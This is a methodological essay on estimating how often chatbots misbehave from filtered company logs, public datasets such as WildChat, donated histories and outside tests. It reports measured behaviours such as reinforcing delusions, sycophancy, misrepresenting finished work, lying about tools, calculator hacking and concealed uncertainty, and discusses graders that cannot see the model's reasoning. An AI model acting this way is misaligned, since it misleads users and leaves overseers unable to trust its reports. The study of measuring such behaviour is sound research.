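Suppose the visible rate is 0.1%, and the hidden 40% of use consists of personal chats that people kept out of the data (10% of all use) and business accounts and coding (30%). For reinforcing delusions, someone might assume that the rate is between half and five times the visible rate in the hidden personal chats, and no higher than the visible rate in business and coding use. These assumptions put the overall rate between 0.065% and 0.14%, lowering the earlier upper limit by almost half. For false claims about finished work, the limits might be half to twice the visible rate in the hidden personal chats and one to five times the visible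 rate in business and coding use. The overall rate would then be between 0.095% and 0.23%.

Analysts can also calculate how high the hidden rate would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If a company says that fewer than 1 in 500 conversations (0.2%) show the behaviour, the hidden rate would have to be at least (0.2% − 0.06%) / 0.4 = 0.35% for the claim to be false. Readers can then judge whether a hidden rate 3.5 times the visible one is plausible, which is easier than choosing a factor in advance.

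A very small hidden group can usually be ignored when estimating the overall rate. If selected customers account for 0.1% of use and their rate is five times the visible rate, they raise the overall rate only from 0.1% to 0.1004%. The usual question about such customers is how the model behaves for them, which needs a separate estimate.

### Why a small correlation can ruin a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample that nobody drew at random. Give every conversation in the target population two numbers. R is 1 if the conversation is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and Y is 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The visible rate is the average of R × Y divided by the average of R, which is the coverage c. If θ is the overall rate, subtracting it gives

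v − θ = (average of R × Y − c × θ) / c

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which here are √(c(1 − c)) and √(θ(1 − θ)). Writing r for the correlation gives

v − θ = r × √((1 − c)/c) × √(θ(1 − θ))

Meng calls r the data defect correlation. It is zero when the behavior is equally common in visible and hidden use, and negative when cases are more likely than other conversations to be hidden. The middle term shrinks as coverage grows, and the last term reflects how much conversations vary. The formula assumes only that the grades are correct.

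A random sample of m conversations has a typical squared error of about θ(1 − θ)/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for m gives the number of random records that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ c / ((1 − c) × r²)

Suppose an observer sees 1 million of 10 million conversations, so coverage is 10%, and r is only 0.005, positive or negative. The effective sample size is 0.111 / 0.000025, or about 4,400. The estimate is about 16 standard errors from the true value, so a confidence interval calculated from the million records would not include it. Meng warns that with this kind of error, more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

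The value of 0.005 comes from Meng, who estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in a large 2016 election survey and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters.

A correlation as small as 0.005 matters when a behaviour is rare. If the overall rate is 0.1%, coverage is 10% and r is −0.005, the visible rate is 0.053% and the hidden rate is 0.105%, twice as high. Even if every case were hidden, r would be only about −0.0105. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the limit at the same coverage is −0.0033, so −0.005 would be impossible. Meng warns that such limits become severe when coverage or the rate is close to 0 or 1.

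So for rare behaviour, the ratio of the hidden rate to the visible rate is easier to think about than the correlation. The next table shows the formula's results for 60% coverage and a visible rate of 0.1%.

| Hidden rate compared with visible | Overall rate | Effective sample size of the visible log |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.104% | 650,000 |
| 1.5 times | 0.12% | 30,000 |
| 2 times | 0.14% | 8,700 |
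| 5 times | 0.26% | 1,000 |

These errors stay the same size however many visible conversations the company grades. If the company thinks the hidden rate could easily be twice the visible rate, there is little point in grading millions of visible conversations to estimate the overall rate. Large samples are still useful for comparing groups within the visible part or finding new kinds of failure.

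The correlation can't be estimated from the visible data alone, because R is 1 for every visible record. Estimating it also requires the true overall rate from another source, such as the official result after an election. AI companies have no such benchmark for deception or delusions, but examples from other fields show how large the errors can be.

### The test on vaccination surveys

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of adults with counts of vaccine doses that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from across the country in 2021. Survey researchers rarely have such a benchmark. The survey run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 every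 two weeks, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000 a week.

By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14, and the small poll by about 4. If the CDC's count was off by 5%, the two large errors would change by only about 3 points either way. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of 10 typically would. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to be visible on a chart, whereas the small poll's intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

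The small poll recruited people by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. One wave had only 21 such people among its 995 respondents, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a percentage point. A small hidden group can also shift an estimate of how AI systems behave if its members differ sharply from everyone else.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the benchmark. A later study of 34 German surveys, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, found that 29 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 percentage points. Most of the surveys with significant errors overestimated the rate, but seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated it. Anyone who assumed from the early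 surveys that later ones would also be too low would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who designed the Facebook survey, object to an earlier version of the American study. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that Meng's formula measures error only in estimates of an overall average. They had built the survey to detect changes and compare places. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in late March. By early May, the survey's ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the official one.

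Bradley and colleagues found that the error in the Facebook survey's vaccination estimates grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey showed correctly that vaccination was rising but exaggerated the rise. A change measured from a company's filtered logs may likewise have the right direction but the wrong size. Even the direction is reliable only if the filter lets through much the same part of the population each time. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the events that could change which data are available, and a new default setting could change a measured rate even if the model stayed the same.

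Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that when people answer wrongly, the calculated correlation mixes their errors with selection bias. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also warns that measurement errors in the survey or the benchmark affect this correlation. Grading errors would have the same effect for AI conversations, so a company that obtained a benchmark and found a gap would need to check the grader before attributing the gap to hidden users.

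### Reweighting to known totals

A company can often find out what kinds of use are underrepresented in its visible data. It may know the number of conversations by country, product or length without reading any of them. It can then weight the rate seen in each group's visible conversations by that group's share of all use. The result is correct if visible and hidden conversations in the same group show the behaviour at the same rate, even if the mix of groups differs between visible and hidden use.

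The next example shows how this can fail. Coverage is again 60%, and visible use contains too many personal conversations.

| Kind of use | Share of all use | Share of visible use | Visible rate | Hidden rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 60% | 75% | 0.12% | 0.36% |
| Work | 40% | 25% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The raw visible rate is 0.75 × 0.12% + 0.25 × 0.04% = 0.10%. Reweighting to the true mix of 60% personal and 40% work use gives 0.6 × 0.12% + 0.4 × 0.04% = 0.088%. But people have kept their riskiest personal conversations out of the data. These hidden chats make up 15% of all use and show the behavior at a rate of 0.36%, so the true rate is 0.45 × 0.12% + 0.15 × 0.36% + 0.4 × 0.04% = 0.124%. Reweighting corrected the mix of personal and work use but moved the estimate further from the truth, because the excess of personal chats in the raw data had partly offset the missing riskier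 ones.

The company couldn't detect this from its visible data. It could divide personal use more finely, for example by chat length or time of day, and hope that the hidden and visible chats in each smaller group are more alike. But people often choose a temporary chat because of its subject, which the company may not be allowed to record.

The Household Pulse survey is a real example of this problem. The Census Bureau weighted the answers by education, race, age, sex and state, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views and living in a rural area may explain part of the remaining error, since both are linked to vaccination and the survey didn't weight for either.

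They also reweighted one wave of the small poll using only the age and gender categories in the Facebook survey's published weights. The poll's estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so how the poll recruited people mattered more than the weights.

Reweighting can't correct for a group with no visible conversations. If a study excludes the API completely, it has no API rate to weight, and substituting the consumer chat rate is an assumption about h. Reweighting therefore works best when it is applied to groups with some coverage and combined with separate bounds for groups with none.

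### Which kinds of access would narrow the range?

The easiest improvement is for companies to publish the share of use that each exclusion removes. Williams and colleagues list their filters and the number of conversations they analysed, but not the share of traffic that each filter removed. A reader needs those shares to calculate c and each of the bounds above. The shares would also let the reader set separate limits for each kind of use, which in the earlier example lowered the upper limit from 0.26% to 0.14%. Companies could publish them without showing anyone a private conversation, but would have to combine small groups, because a very fine breakdown might reveal what a single large customer does.

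Secure research access would narrow the range much more if it included the hidden conversations. Researchers could run a grader inside the company's systems and receive only the counts. Suppose it graded 10,000 random conversations from the hidden 40% and found 10 cases. The estimated hidden rate, h, would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The overall rate would then lie between about 0.08% and 0.13%, assuming correct grades and a precise visible rate. This sample would narrow the range more than any number of visible conversations could, because it measures h instead of assuming it.

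Where contracts or privacy law forbid even automated grading of some conversations, a company could ask the people concerned for permission. If those responsible for 30% of the hidden use agreed, coverage would rise from 60% to 72%, and the gap between the worst-case bounds would fall from 40 to 28 percentage points. The gain is modest because people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

An outside auditor who examines a company's logs can check whether the company applied its filters as described, drew the sample properly and graded it accurately. Arnold Barnett's review of YouTube's method was an audit of this kind. Such an audit makes the visible rate more trustworthy but does not reduce the hidden share, unless the auditor is also allowed to sample traffic that the company's researchers excluded. An audit that covers only a company's safety procedures need not reveal any usage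 data.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can compel very large online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service, and the company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. For a worldwide estimate, this access could at most establish the rate within European use. If that use were 15% of the total, estimating the rate for the other 85% would still require data from elsewhere or an assumption that Europeans use the product like everyone else.

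A right of access does not help if a company keeps no records. To include zero-retention customers, the provider would have to run a grader while the model answers and keep only a count, if the contract allows it. Otherwise, the customers would have to grade their own logs and report the totals.

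## Can public or donated conversations stand in for private logs?

Most researchers have no access to a company's logs, so they work with conversations that people have published or donated for study. Neither kind is a random sample. The size of the possible bias depends on who took part and on whether they agreed to share a conversation before it began or after seeing how it went.

### How conversations become public

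Yu and colleagues took their prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of chats from a public website that gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe it as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. In their random sample of about 100,000 conversations, some 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

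Users agreed to share their conversations before typing anything, so the outcome of a conversation could not affect that decision. But people with something private to discuss had good reason to avoid the service, and people who already paid for ChatGPT had little reason to use it. The public release also leaves out conversations that moderation software flagged, so a researcher who replays it to find out how often a model helps with wrongdoing starts without many of the relevant prompts. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, used a larger, restricted version that keeps the flagged conversations.

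LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. Kireyev describes its users as skewing towards enthusiasts and testers. The dataset has no timestamps or user identifiers, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate per user or tell whether one persistent tester supplied most of the cases of a given behavior.

The LMSYS collection also contains far more English than a worldwide estimate would need. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found that 76.3% of 600 sampled LMSYS conversations were in English, compared with 25.9% of the world's internet users, a figure they cite from the International Telecommunication Union. Chinese made up 1.8% of the sample against 19.4% of internet users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. The skew relative to chatbot use may be smaller, because these figures compare conversations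 with people, and some people who speak another language at home write to chatbots in English. Even so, the collection holds very little evidence on some languages. If Arabic has the same share of the full million conversations, about 1,700 are in Arabic, and finding no cases among them would only rule out rates above about 0.18%.

People share a conversation after seeing how it turned out and deciding it is worth showing to others. Suppose they share 1 in 1,000 ordinary chats but 1 in 100 of those in which the chatbot does something bizarre. If bizarre behaviour occurs in 0.1% of all chats, it would appear in about 1% of shared chats.

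The Washington Post analysed 47,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations whose shared links the Internet Archive had preserved. Its method note, quoted in *chatgpt usage*, gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for topics in a random sample of 500. That margin is correct for 500 chats drawn from those 47,000, but it doesn't measure how well the 47,000 represent ChatGPT use in general.

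*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) compares WildChat with ShareChat, a collection of shared links from several chatbots. ShareChat conversations were about twice as long, averaging 6.9 exchanges against 3.3. ShareChat users questioned or disputed 30.3% of the answers they could have checked, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. When an answer came with reasoning text, ShareChat users leaned towards disputing it, while WildChat users leaned towards asking for support. The two collections cover different chatbots and different people, so it is unclear which caused this reversal. A finding from one public collection may not hold in another.

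Exported chats can also lose information that a grader needs. Among Perplexity answers in ShareChat that referred to a source in words, 39.8% had no link or source attached in the released data. A grader looking for invented citations could count these as fabrications, even though the export may have dropped the link.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Finding out how wrong these skews would make an estimate requires comparing a public collection with private logs, as OpenAI did in June 2026. The company replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of several models, graded the new final replies, and compared the results with the rates it had measured in real use.

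Williams and colleagues report the test in a paper, and two of them, Sheahan and Carroll, also report it in a blog post. The figures differ because the blog post adds two older models. An error of 2 means the forecast was double or half the real rate.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error, all behaviours | 2.44 times | Not given as an average; 95% of forecasts within about 11 times |
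| Average error for misaligned conduct, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The same, reasoning hidden | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |
| Comparing models | Picks the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

Forecasts from replaying recent private conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75 for the paper's three models. WildChat's factor of 2.44 was clearly worse, but still better than one might expect from chats that were two to three years old. If 20 in 100,000 real replies show a behaviour, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 8 or about 49 in 100,000. That is precise enough to distinguish a fault in 1 of 500 replies from one in 1 of 50,000. Replaying WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although no model in the original chats had this fault.

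WildChat is much less useful for deciding whether a new model is better than the last one. Comparisons based on it picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. This is probably because most changes are small. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 behaviours changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which an error of a factor of 2.44 easily hides.

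Some of that error comes from chance, not from who used WildChat. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of 100,000 replies gives about five cases in a sample of this size, and the 95% confidence interval for five cases runs from about 1.6 to 11.7. Replaying more of WildChat would reduce this part of the error.

The results were far worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools: misrepresenting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. That multiple seems inconsistent with the averages in the table. An error can't be smaller than 1, so six errors of that size would push an ordinary average over all 19 behaviours above 12. It is believable that the errors were larger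 for these six, because WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, but the multiple is not reliable. The six include most of the behaviours that anyone studying deception would want to measure. OpenAI also made the comparison with ChatGPT conversations, which involve much less agent work than its coding tool Codex, so the test provides little evidence about coding agents.

An outside researcher would probably do worse than OpenAI did, even with the same conversations. OpenAI ran WildChat through the full system its users reach, including the safety layers around the model, whereas an outsider usually has only the API. OpenAI also used the same graders for the forecast and the real rate, so the graders' errors largely cancelled out. A researcher with a stricter or looser grader could get a very different rate from the same replies.

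### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outsiders can't see a model's raw reasoning either, and OpenAI tested how much this matters. It could affect only the estimates for misaligned conduct, because OpenAI's graders for forbidden content don't use the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the blog post. The paper's difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the test included so few behaviours that it could easily have missed a real increase in error.

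Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the average does not show. The grader could still see the model's tool calls, which are often enough to reveal an invented search result. But for concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. OpenAI defines fabricated facts by what the reasoning reveals, so a grader without the reasoning has to measure something else, such as whether the statement is wrong, which would also count honest mistakes.

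### Would this work for other companies' models?

Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts how other companies' models behave as well as it does for OpenAI's, because it consists of older ChatGPT conversations. Today's ChatGPT users may well resemble WildChat's users more than other products' users do. Software development makes up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and a companion app would differ from WildChat in other ways.

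Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. The two methods ranked those eleven almost identically, with a correlation of 0.973.

This agreement is limited evidence because Petri's scores don't come from real use. It shows that the two tests rank models similarly, which they could do even if neither predicts how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly pick up common failures, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare and serious ones Petri is meant to find. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model might favour other OpenAI models when grading. They got nearly the same order when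 they repeated the grading with o3, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Other companies could resolve this by repeating OpenAI's comparison on their own logs and publishing only the errors. Until one does, a WildChat replay of another company's chatbot is reasonable evidence about which ordinary chat failures are common and which are rare, but its error may not be 2.44.

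### Asking what refusals cause

For some questions, a fair comparison within a collection matters more than whether the collection is representative. Kireyev asked whether a refusal makes users give up. Directly comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make risky requests are less likely to continue even when the model answers.

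Kireyev's method estimates how much a refusal changes the chance that a user sends another message. It relies on randomness in the model's responses. Because the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, two users who send nearly the same words can get different treatment by chance. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster speech. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. The analysis adjusts for the text of the prompt and a risk score.

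The study covered 15 models in LMSYS and WildChat. Four of them appear in two pools of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and pool, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models, such as Koala-13b, where it reduced a raw gap of 21 points to 3.

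The main assumption is that nothing else about the prompt affects both the refusal and the user's next step. An attempt to get round the model's rules would violate this assumption if the model detected it but the text analysis missed it. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor like this would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. A weaker one could overturn the result in the other seven.

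Even a sound comparison depends on who is in the data. A refusal by GPT-4o made users 7.6 points less likely to continue in WildChat's general traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in a sample weighted towards risky requests. Refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue, although the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev used a language model to classify what these users did next, and 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the request. Many of these users were evidently testing the model's limits. Many conversations also came from the same people. Allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so roughly 30,000 conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

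### Donated histories

Donated chat histories show what the same people did over months or years, in the product they normally use. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an opt-in panel of 73,852 US residents gave researchers their ChatGPT chats from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about 52 per person.

Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. Under a broader definition that includes emotional support, the share was 22%. A fifth of those conversations, or about 4.4% of the total, were for emotional support. A language model identified each conversation's main subject from the user's side alone, so the subject figures estimate the weights w but not p, how often ChatGPT responded badly. A researcher who has an estimate of p from another source can combine it with these weights. For example,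 if a chatbot mishandled 1 in 1,000 emotional-support conversations, those failures alone would add 4.4 per 100,000 to the rate across all conversations.

A panel of this size could also give good per-user estimates, which are hard to get from WildChat and impossible from LMSYS. If a behaviour affected 1 in 1,000 panel members, about 66 of the adults would be affected, giving an interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.13%. But that interval covers only sampling error, and people who let a university read a year of their chats may well have less to hide than those who refuse, or may care less about privacy.

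Researchers can partly check a panel by comparing it with totals that the company publishes. OpenAI releases figures on what people use ChatGPT for, including the share of messages that concern work and the shares in which users ask for information, want a task done or express feelings. To make the comparison, researchers would need to count messages instead of conversations and allow for the panel being American. If the panel's mix were very different, they could reweight it, though reweighting has limits. A matching mix would be mildly reassuring, but it would not show that the panel's most sensitive conversations resemble everyone else's.

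Donated histories can also show how behavior changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that, in participants' own records, ChatGPT increasingly described itself in human terms, and conversations in which users took up a suggestion from the model became four times as common over the period. These trends may mislead, because people who gave up on ChatGPT early are unlikely to donate a history today. If users who disliked the more humanlike style left, the remaining histories would overstate how much the average user welcomed it.

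A chat history usually covers one service. Panels that record browsing can cover several, though they tend to be smaller. National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* reports an active panel of 2,000 to 3,000 people and announces data on their use of generative AI. In a panel of 2,500, a problem affecting 0.07% of users in a given week would affect about two people that week.

### What people say and what their histories show

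Asking people about their use of AI would be much cheaper than collecting their histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, did both with workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They measured the workers' use of ChatGPT to help with a study, rather than the AI's behaviour, but their results are a good guide to how far the two methods can differ.

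In July 2026 they surveyed 2,500 workers. Of the 504 whom they asked directly, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. The others took a list experiment, in which people see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count between lists with and without it estimates the share of people it applies to, without revealing anyone's answer. That estimate was 14.2%. Together, the two methods suggest that about one worker in eight admits to it.

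In the other half of the study, the researchers went back to 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to an unrelated project months earlier. Of these, 425 also uploaded their Prolific records, and 408 had usable data, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a worker was doing a study, and a language model judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answer. ChatGPT had contributed at least once for 68.4% of workers, but in only 1.00% of submissions.

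It is tempting to conclude that five in six AI users hide it. But the two groups differ in several ways.

| | Workers surveyed | Workers who donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,500 | 408 |
| Use ChatGPT at least weekly | 63% | All, by design |
| Live in the UK | 71% | 40% |
| Live in the US | 24% | 48% |
| Aged 55 or over | 17% | 8% |
| Have used AI on a study | 11% (asked directly) or 14% (list) | 68% (observed) |

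The difference in ChatGPT use can't explain the whole gap. If the donors are typical of weekly users, and nobody who uses ChatGPT less often has ever used it on a study, then about 43% of the surveyed workers (0.63 × 68.4%) should have used it on one. That is still three to four times the share who reported doing so. The donors may also be unusual in other ways, since only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier project donated a history.

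Forgetting probably accounts for part of the rest. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help once, two years ago, may honestly say no. Embarrassment may matter less, since hiding individual answers did not clearly raise the figure. But the list estimate's interval runs from 9.7% to 18.7%, so a modest effect is still possible.

The 68.4% may be too high, because a single false alarm is enough to count a worker. In a check of 100 submissions during which the worker had also used ChatGPT, the language model's label differed from a human's on 12. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of such submissions when ChatGPT did not help, a worker with 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate per submission is less sensitive to these errors. It would fall to about 0.8% if all 12 differences were false alarms and rise to about 1.2%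 if all were missed cases.

The histories also miss some AI use, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT and 76.5% of the donors used another chatbot more than once a month. Sehgal and colleagues therefore leave open whether 1% is too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. The confidence interval for the 1% estimate, 0.72% to 1.32%, is wide for a sample of 712,930 submissions because 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. The sample is about as informative as 4,200 independent submissions. Without those 21 workers, the rate would have been 0.40%.

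People in this study donated their chats before anyone asked for their Prolific records, and the later invitation did not mention the link between the two. They therefore had little opportunity to withhold their chats because of what they would reveal about their work. The 342 people who did not supply usable Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as the 425 who did. Researchers studying delusions or deception could copy this design by collecting chat histories for a broad purpose and, with suitable consent, choosing afterwards which behaviour to grade.

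Answers to direct questions can also vary widely between groups. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used AI to fill it out, and told them their answer would not affect their pay. Nobody recruited through Prolific said yes, while 38.8% of those recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk did. Most of the latter had already aroused suspicion by copying and pasting, but according to the paper, some may have been choosing answers at random.

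Self-report also misses AI behaviour that users don't notice. Workers know when they have used ChatGPT, but users who believe a chatbot's false reply can't report that it deceived them. A donated history still contains the reply, and a grader may recognise it as false.

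## What does testing a product from outside measure?

Researchers who have neither logs nor donated chats can run an outside test, in which they write prompts or play a user, send the messages to a product and grade the replies. The German broadcaster DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes one of the largest such tests. Public broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions, and journalists graded more than 3,000 replies in 14 languages. In an earlier round, according to DW, the BBC found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked.

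Like a benchmark score, such a figure estimates p, the chance of failure, for the questions the broadcasters chose, not the rate at which these products fail in use.

### From a failure share to a rate

Suppose a product fails on 50% of a set of test prompts. Let w be the share of all conversations that resemble those prompts, and let q be the chance of the same failure in all other conversations. Then

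rate = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × q

The table sets q at 10 per 100,000 and varies w.

| Share of conversations that resemble the test | Failures in those conversations, per 100,000 of all use | Failures in all conversations, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 5,009 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The test result is the same in every row, but the overall rate varies almost 500-fold. In the last row, 95% of the failures happen in conversations that the test doesn't cover.

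If someone else has estimated w, an outside test can supply the rate to multiply it by. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to several AI products. Of the ChatGPT app's replies that recommended something, 79% expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick would be". The paper cites a 2025 estimate that about 2% of ChatGPT conversations ask for product or service recommendations. Multiplying the two suggests that ChatGPT expresses such a preference in about 1.6% of conversations, or somewhat less, since some replies recommended nothing. This figure is rough because the test left out services and very specific requests, and the 2% may have changed.

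The precision of p depends more on the number of different prompts than on the number of replies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each question three times. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the product, some of the three replies called something "the best" and others didn't. One reply per question is a noisy measure of how a product handles that question, but repeating the question doesn't add new situations. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 replies about health, all on the same 11 topics. Scherr calculated that they carried as much information as 29 to 163 independent replies, depending on the outcome.

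### Does the API behave like the app?

Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, while most of the public uses an app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues at Princeton University compared how often ChatGPT encourages disordered or conspiratorial thinking in each. They used 14 opening messages, mostly about conspiracy theories or from someone showing signs of mania or psychosis. They tried each message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the app by hand.

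Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | API | App | API minus app (95% interval) |
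|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 5.3 (1.4 to 9.2) |
| GPT-4o, helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | −2.1 (−3.5 to −0.7) |
| GPT-5, harmful | 1.95 | 2.26 | −0.3 (−1.8 to 1.2) |
| GPT-5, helpful | 5.05 | 3.22 | 1.8 (−0.2 to 3.9) |

GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. GPT-5 scored slightly lower through the API, but a difference that small could easily be chance. GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o in both settings, but GPT-4o's harmful score was 3.3 times GPT-5's in the app and 6.5 times through the API, so a researcher with only API results would have overestimated the improvement about twofold.

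OpenAI describes the API versions that Kirgis and colleagues used as matching the models in ChatGPT. But the app may add its own instructions and safety filters, and OpenAI has said that it may pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. The team saw no sign of this switching through the API. Switching in the app would fit their largest contrast: GPT-4o's score for suggesting outside help was 40 times as high in the app as through the API. If switching explains the difference, some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the app came from a different model.

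The gap also depended on conversation length. GPT-4o began reinforcing delusions and escalating much sooner through the API, but the two routes converged after about turn 15, so a five-turn test would have shown a larger difference than a twenty-turn test.

Each average comes from only 14 conversations, and the scores don't show what share of replies had the behaviour. They combine the number of instances with their strength, so a score of 2 could mean two mild instances or one moderate one. The two graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. The graders agreed fairly well on whether a reply suggested outside help (a kappa of 0.73) but hardly at all on harmful advice (0.13). The main results still held with either grader, and with GPT-5 as a third. The same API test had given very different results for GPT-5 two months earlier, so the comparison can also go out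 of date quickly.

### Moderation and sources

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether apps restrict their replies more than APIs do. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects, such as religion and hate speech, to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API. Graders then decided which of the two replies to each statement was more restricted, if either. The table gives the number of statements for which they saw a difference.

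| Grader | Gemini: app more restricted | Gemini: API more restricted | ChatGPT: app more restricted | ChatGPT: API more restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers, judging together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps are consistently more restrictive than the API. Every grader's results leaned that way, but the human grades alone are compatible with no difference. The large gaps come from Claude's grades, which matched the human grades on only 14% of the ChatGPT comparisons. Reply length is firmer evidence that the app and the API differ. ChatGPT's replies were about twice as long in the app as through the API, while Gemini's were a quarter shorter in the app.

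A chatbot's sources are easier to count than instances of restraint, and the evidence about them is stronger. Researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to news questions over five weeks. The Decoder reports that two news sites owned by Axel Springer, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, made up about 13% of references in the web app and 2% through the API. The team's *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* says that the API tended to cite encyclopedias and lesser-known sites. Someone who used only the API to test whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI's business partners would probably have missed the pattern in the web app.

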